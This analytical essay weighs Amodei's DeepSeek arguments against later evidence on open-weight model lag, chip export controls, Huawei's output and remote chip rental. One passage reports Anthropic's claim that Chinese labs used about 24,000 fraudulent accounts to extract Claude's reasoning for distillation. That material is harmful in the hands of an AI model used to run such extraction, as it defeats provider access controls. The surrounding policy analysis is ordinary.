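*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a public closed model first reached each major open-weight model's score to when the open model became available. R1 was 130 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows daily until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so China leads the US by about three months in open-weight models.

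Other measures are more favorable to Amodei. *How far behind are open models?* (2026) used 17 benchmarks and put open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private results deserve more weight. The gap was also smallest around the release of R1, the period when, according to Amodei, newcomers had their best chance. Epoch AI put the average lag at three months on its own capabilities index in October 2025, and later found an average of four months since January 2026.

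The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from China's Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. But this gap may have narrowed since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measured a lag of four to seven months for recent models, including DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

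None of these directly measures China against the US. They leave out Chinese models whose weights are private, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with models they didn't release. Still, a lag of two to ten months means followers were clearly still able to catch up. Amodei may have been right that catching up was unusually easy when R1 came out, but he was wrong about how soon that would end.

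### Training on Claude's answers

Reports in January 2025 suggested that DeepSeek had trained its models on the outputs of Western ones. In this technique, called distillation, one model learns from another, usually a stronger one. Amodei took no position on the reports and accepted DeepSeek's account of its training. Guo and colleagues later wrote that they had pretrained V3 only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly.

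In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic directly accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said it traced the campaigns to the three companies through internet addresses, request data, signs in the infrastructure they used and, in some cases, confirmation from industry partners. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

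DeepSeek had the smallest share, just over 150,000 exchanges, compared with more than 13 million for MiniMax and 3.4 million for Moonshot. That is still sizable next to the roughly 800,000 examples DeepSeek had used for one stage of R1's training. According to Anthropic, some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the step-by-step reasoning behind a finished answer, which is useful for training a reasoning model. Others had Claude grade answers or write replies to politically sensitive questions that would get past Chinese censors.

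Anthropic did not link these exchanges to V3 or R1, so they give no reason to redo the 2025 arithmetic. They matter more for the current gap between Chinese and American models. If Chinese developers learn partly from Claude, their training costs leave out some of what it took to reach that level, and their models could fall further behind if Anthropic cut off their access. Anthropic asserted that their progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but its evidence was about traffic and did not measure how much the exchanges improved any model.

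## Did DeepSeek's success weaken the case for chip export controls?

DeepSeek's success did little to weaken Amodei's case for export controls, because he did not expect the controls to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China. Later events weakened it more. Chinese companies rented very large numbers of American chips abroad, and their best models stayed within months of the American ones despite having far less computing power.

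### The argument

Amodei and Pottinger (2025), in *Trump Can Keep America’s AI Advantage*, had called for stronger controls two weeks before R1 came out. They wanted the incoming administration to track chip exports and to stop Chinese shell companies from setting up data centres in countries that could still import the best chips. Amodei's essay on DeepSeek gave the case a tighter form:

1. AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything will take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. It will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
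2. Several US companies will have that many chips.
3. China will not be able to make enough competitive chips of its own by then.
4. Smugglers can supply tens of thousands of chips but not millions, because $1 billion of trade is much easier to hide than $10 billion or $100 billion.
5. Well-enforced export controls therefore decide whether China gets the chips.

If China gets the chips, Amodei expected a "bipolar" world in which both the US and China have such AI. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. If China does not get the chips, he expected a "unipolar" world, at least for a while, in which only the US and its allies have the technology. He argued that this lead could last because AI systems can help build even smarter ones.

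On this view, DeepSeek's efficiency is a reason to keep the controls, because a company that can do more with each chip loses more for each one it cannot buy.

Amodei wrote that he did not see DeepSeek's researchers as adversaries. He worried about the authoritarian government they answer to, and wanted to deny it military dominance but not better medicine. According to GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?*, many people working on AI in China responded by saying publicly that they had lost their basic respect for him and for Anthropic.

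### DeepSeek's chips

Amodei sorted DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips by what the export rules had allowed:

| Chip | US rule for China | Amodei's reading |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | Banned since its release | Any that DeepSeek had were smuggled |
| H800 | Allowed until October 2023 | Probably shipped before the ban |
| H20 | Still allowed in January 2025 | Legal, but should be banned |

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, he estimated the number of H100s at about 10,000, a fifth of the total. He added that a shell company might have used them in another country. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's work complied fully with the export rules.

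Amodei took this mix of chips as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have had only H100s. GenAI Assembling accused him of contradicting himself by alleging smuggling and then denying that the controls had failed. The two claims are compatible if the controls only have to keep China from getting millions of chips, but in that case DeepSeek's 50,000 chips are weak evidence of whether the controls work.

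Amodei wanted the H20 banned because of reasoning models. The H20 is poor at training but good at inference, which means running a model to generate output. Training a reasoning model involves a lot of inference because the model writes out so many attempts. Amodei suggested that DeepSeek might have used H20s for part of R1's training. DeepSeek's later paper reported H800s for those runs, so this guess has no support, though his point about inference still holds.

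Later evidence has not settled where most of the 50,000 chips came from. In June 2025 an unnamed US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get around the controls. Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, but neither side published proof.

### Objections to the policy

On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls may have sped up China's progress by forcing its engineers to use limited computing power well. Once China makes its own advanced chips, the paper argued, it will have both the skill and the computing power. Amodei in effect replied that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason it innovated. Its methods were also public,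 so American companies with more chips could use them too. Scarcity probably did push DeepSeek towards some of its engineering, but that gain is small compared with the disadvantage of having too few chips.

Brookings also objected that the controls cost American companies sales. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that giving up the Chinese market is "a disservice to our country". A related argument is that every chip Nvidia cannot sell in China creates demand for Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips. Amodei conceded to ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years, but he thought this hardly mattered because he expected the critical period to come in 2026 or 2027, or by 2030 at the latest. The case for controls is therefore much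 weaker for anyone who expects slower progress in AI.

In *AI Geopolitics debate*, Gary Marcus, a writer on AI and a long-standing critic of large language models, pointed out that nobody knows whether human-level AI needs millions of chips, the claim the argument starts from. He noted that a human brain runs on about 20 watts and said that a few hundred chips might be enough with the right software. He also called the dates made up and offered Amodei a $100,000 bet that such AI would not exist by the end of 2027.

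Amodei's best reply is that a company with more chips also gains more from better software. That protects an American lead but not a monopoly. By his own guess, the cost of a given level of performance falls 4x a year. At that rate, a model that needs a million chips today would need 250,000 in a year and about 62,000 in two, which is close to what DeepSeek reportedly had already. Smugglers could then supply enough chips for the same model, even if American companies had moved on to a better one.

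He seems to accept this. The essay refers to a "commanding and long-lasting lead", but he told ChinaTalk that a lead of more than two years "isn't feasible".

A lead could also vanish if China stole a finished model. Amodei had said in 2023 that a state that made stealing one its top priority would succeed. He told ChinaTalk that preventing this for two years would be "quite challenging" but possible, with help from US counterintelligence and from AI models that are good at cybersecurity. He said Anthropic's security at the time was fairly ordinary for a technology company. A better answer to the risk of theft is that a stolen model still needs chips. A country with few of them can run fewer copies, and Amodei thought it would also struggle to use the model to develop the next one.

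Many people who worry about AI safety think that aiming for dominance makes a reckless race more likely. Amodei answered that an even race is more dangerous, because neither side can risk slowing down. With a two-year lead, the US could use perhaps six months of it to make its systems safe. He favoured export controls because they widen the lead without making American companies go faster. He doubted that the US and China could agree to slow down without very strong evidence of danger. This argument is more persuasive than the essay, which never mentions the safety buffer, but it depends on American companies using the time for safety, which the export rules don't require.

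He also told ChinaTalk that China could share in the benefits by renting American models for work such as drug development, with military uses blocked, though Anthropic does not sell such access in China.

Marcus and GenAI Assembling both pointed to Anthropic's commercial interest in the controls, which hold back competitors and leave more Nvidia chips for American buyers. But Amodei supported the controls before R1 made DeepSeek famous. Nvidia has an equally plain interest in opposing them, so the premises have to be checked whoever puts them forward.

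### What Washington did

The Biden administration issued its AI diffusion rule in January 2025, during its last full week in office. The rule sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips the middle tier could import, partly to stop China from getting chips through those countries. *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance* (Jones, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported the rule and in March asked the new administration for tighter controls.

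The Trump administration first tightened export controls, then loosened them. In April 2025 it began to require licences for the H20, which stopped sales and gave Amodei the ban he had asked for. In May it announced that it would rescind the diffusion rule, days before companies had to comply. In July it promised Nvidia licences to sell the H20, and Anthropic criticised the reversal.

The next decision concerned a much stronger chip, the H200. It has more memory than the H100 and matches its arithmetic speed, which is more than six times that of the H20. On 2 December 2025 Tarun Chhabra, an Anthropic executive who had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, testified to the Senate that even the Biden administration had not acted decisively or rapidly enough (Chhabra, 2025). His main point was access to advanced chips. Later that month Trump said he would let approved Chinese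 customers buy the H200.

The US formally changed its policy in January 2026, when it began to review H200 applications one by one. The chips passed through the US on their way from Taiwan so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. At Davos that month, Amodei compared selling such chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea (TBPN Digest, *Dario Amodei at Davos*, 2026).

AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but that China restricted imports to reduce its dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies got about 10,000 H200s each, while around 600,000 remained in Hong Kong pending Chinese approval. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain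 why.

The day before, the Commerce Department had moved against Chinese companies renting chips overseas. A Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Under the new rule, overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Parekh (2026) noted in *AI* that existing data centres have 90 days to get a licence, which gives them until about mid-February 2027.

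Amodei and Pottinger had asked for something like this in January 2025. A few weeks later, though, Amodei told ChinaTalk that renting was "of less immediate concern" because the US can cut off a rented chip at once, while a chip inside China can train one model after another. But he said large-scale renting would have to stop eventually.

In December 2026 the rental rule is in force and Nvidia is not shipping H200s to China, though the US still has a policy of considering licences for them. Politics could push the controls in either direction. Huang resigned in November over an affair with a businesswoman whose former company, Megaspeed, is under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips to China. He returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied for him. ChinaTechNews' *How Jensen Huang’s Nvidia return could deepen US rift over China chip* (2026) describes a White House that wants steady relations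 with Beijing and an incoming Democratic-led Congress that wants tighter controls. The House has already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access.

### The gap in computing power

Amodei was right that American companies would have enormous numbers of chips. The best comparison is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI's study of a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that is among the largest in China. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site held about 113,000 Huawei Ascend chips, with the computing power of 81,000 H100s. The uncertainty is large, from 36,000 to 141,000.

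The world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much, or more than 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia's newer chips each do the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the site may hold fewer than half a million actual chips. The scale is roughly what Amodei expected, though whether an American company has "millions of chips" depends on how one counts them.

He was also mostly right about Chinese production. Huawei had sold about 1.5 million of its two main AI chips by March 2026, so China can make chips in large numbers, but they are much weaker than Nvidia's. The 907,000 sold of the better chip, at 0.76 of an H100 each, add up to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, well short of Colossus 2 alone. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

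Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. But by then Nvidia should get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte as Huawei does, so Huawei would still be far behind. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply, it would produce about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

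The op-ed's claim that China was in no position to export chips has also held up. In September 2026, Huawei shelved its plans to sell AI chips abroad because it could not meet demand at home (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*).

DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips. It said in December 2026 that Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Serving live traffic is inference, which is easier to move to a new chip than training. DeepSeek also reportedly plans to install 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia (Hart, *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, 2026). Projections in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) imply that each chip has about half the computing power of an H100. The cluster would therefore equal roughly 78,000 H100s, about the size of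 Huawei's site today and a fourteenth of Colossus 2.

The case for controls was weakest on China's access to foreign chips. In his essay, Amodei considered whether China could make or smuggle millions of chips, but not whether it could rent them. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, put China's remote access to foreign computing at the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026. Its forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 predates the new rule. Parekh, citing The Information, wrote that Moonshot got the vast majority of its Nvidia computing this way and relied on it to train Kimi K3. Brookings had correctly named remote access as a weakness of the controls in January 2025.

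In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. That is a higher bar than Amodei's. His dates may still prove too early, but they look much less made up than they did when Marcus offered his bet. The group relied mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Amodei thought this kind of speedup could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

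### What the controls caused

The controls very probably explain much of Huawei's weakness. They block its access to the equipment and memory it would need to make more and better chips, and Chinese buyers want more chips than it can supply. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, the host, Jordan Schneider, suggested that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, would be ahead of Intel by now without the controls. Chhabra agreed that the race would be much tighter. However, he helped make the policy, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

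Beijing itself caused some of the gap in computing power. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than seven times the computing power of Huawei's Inner Mongolia site, and the US had already agreed to their sale. The controls gave China a strong reason to want its own chips, but China kept pursuing them after Washington relaxed the rules. That counts against Huang's hope that selling to China would keep it dependent on Nvidia.

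The controls' effect on Chinese AI models is much less clear. The best of them are only months behind American models, despite having far less computing power. Rented chips, distillation from those American models and good engineering each explain some of that. How much each contributes may become clearer now that the US is restricting rentals and American companies are policing distillation more aggressively. According to Parekh's account, DeepSeek researchers estimated in October that the American lead could grow from between three and six months to nine if distillation stopped completely. That would be a real setback for DeepSeek, but it would fall far short of leaving only the US and its allies with powerful AI.
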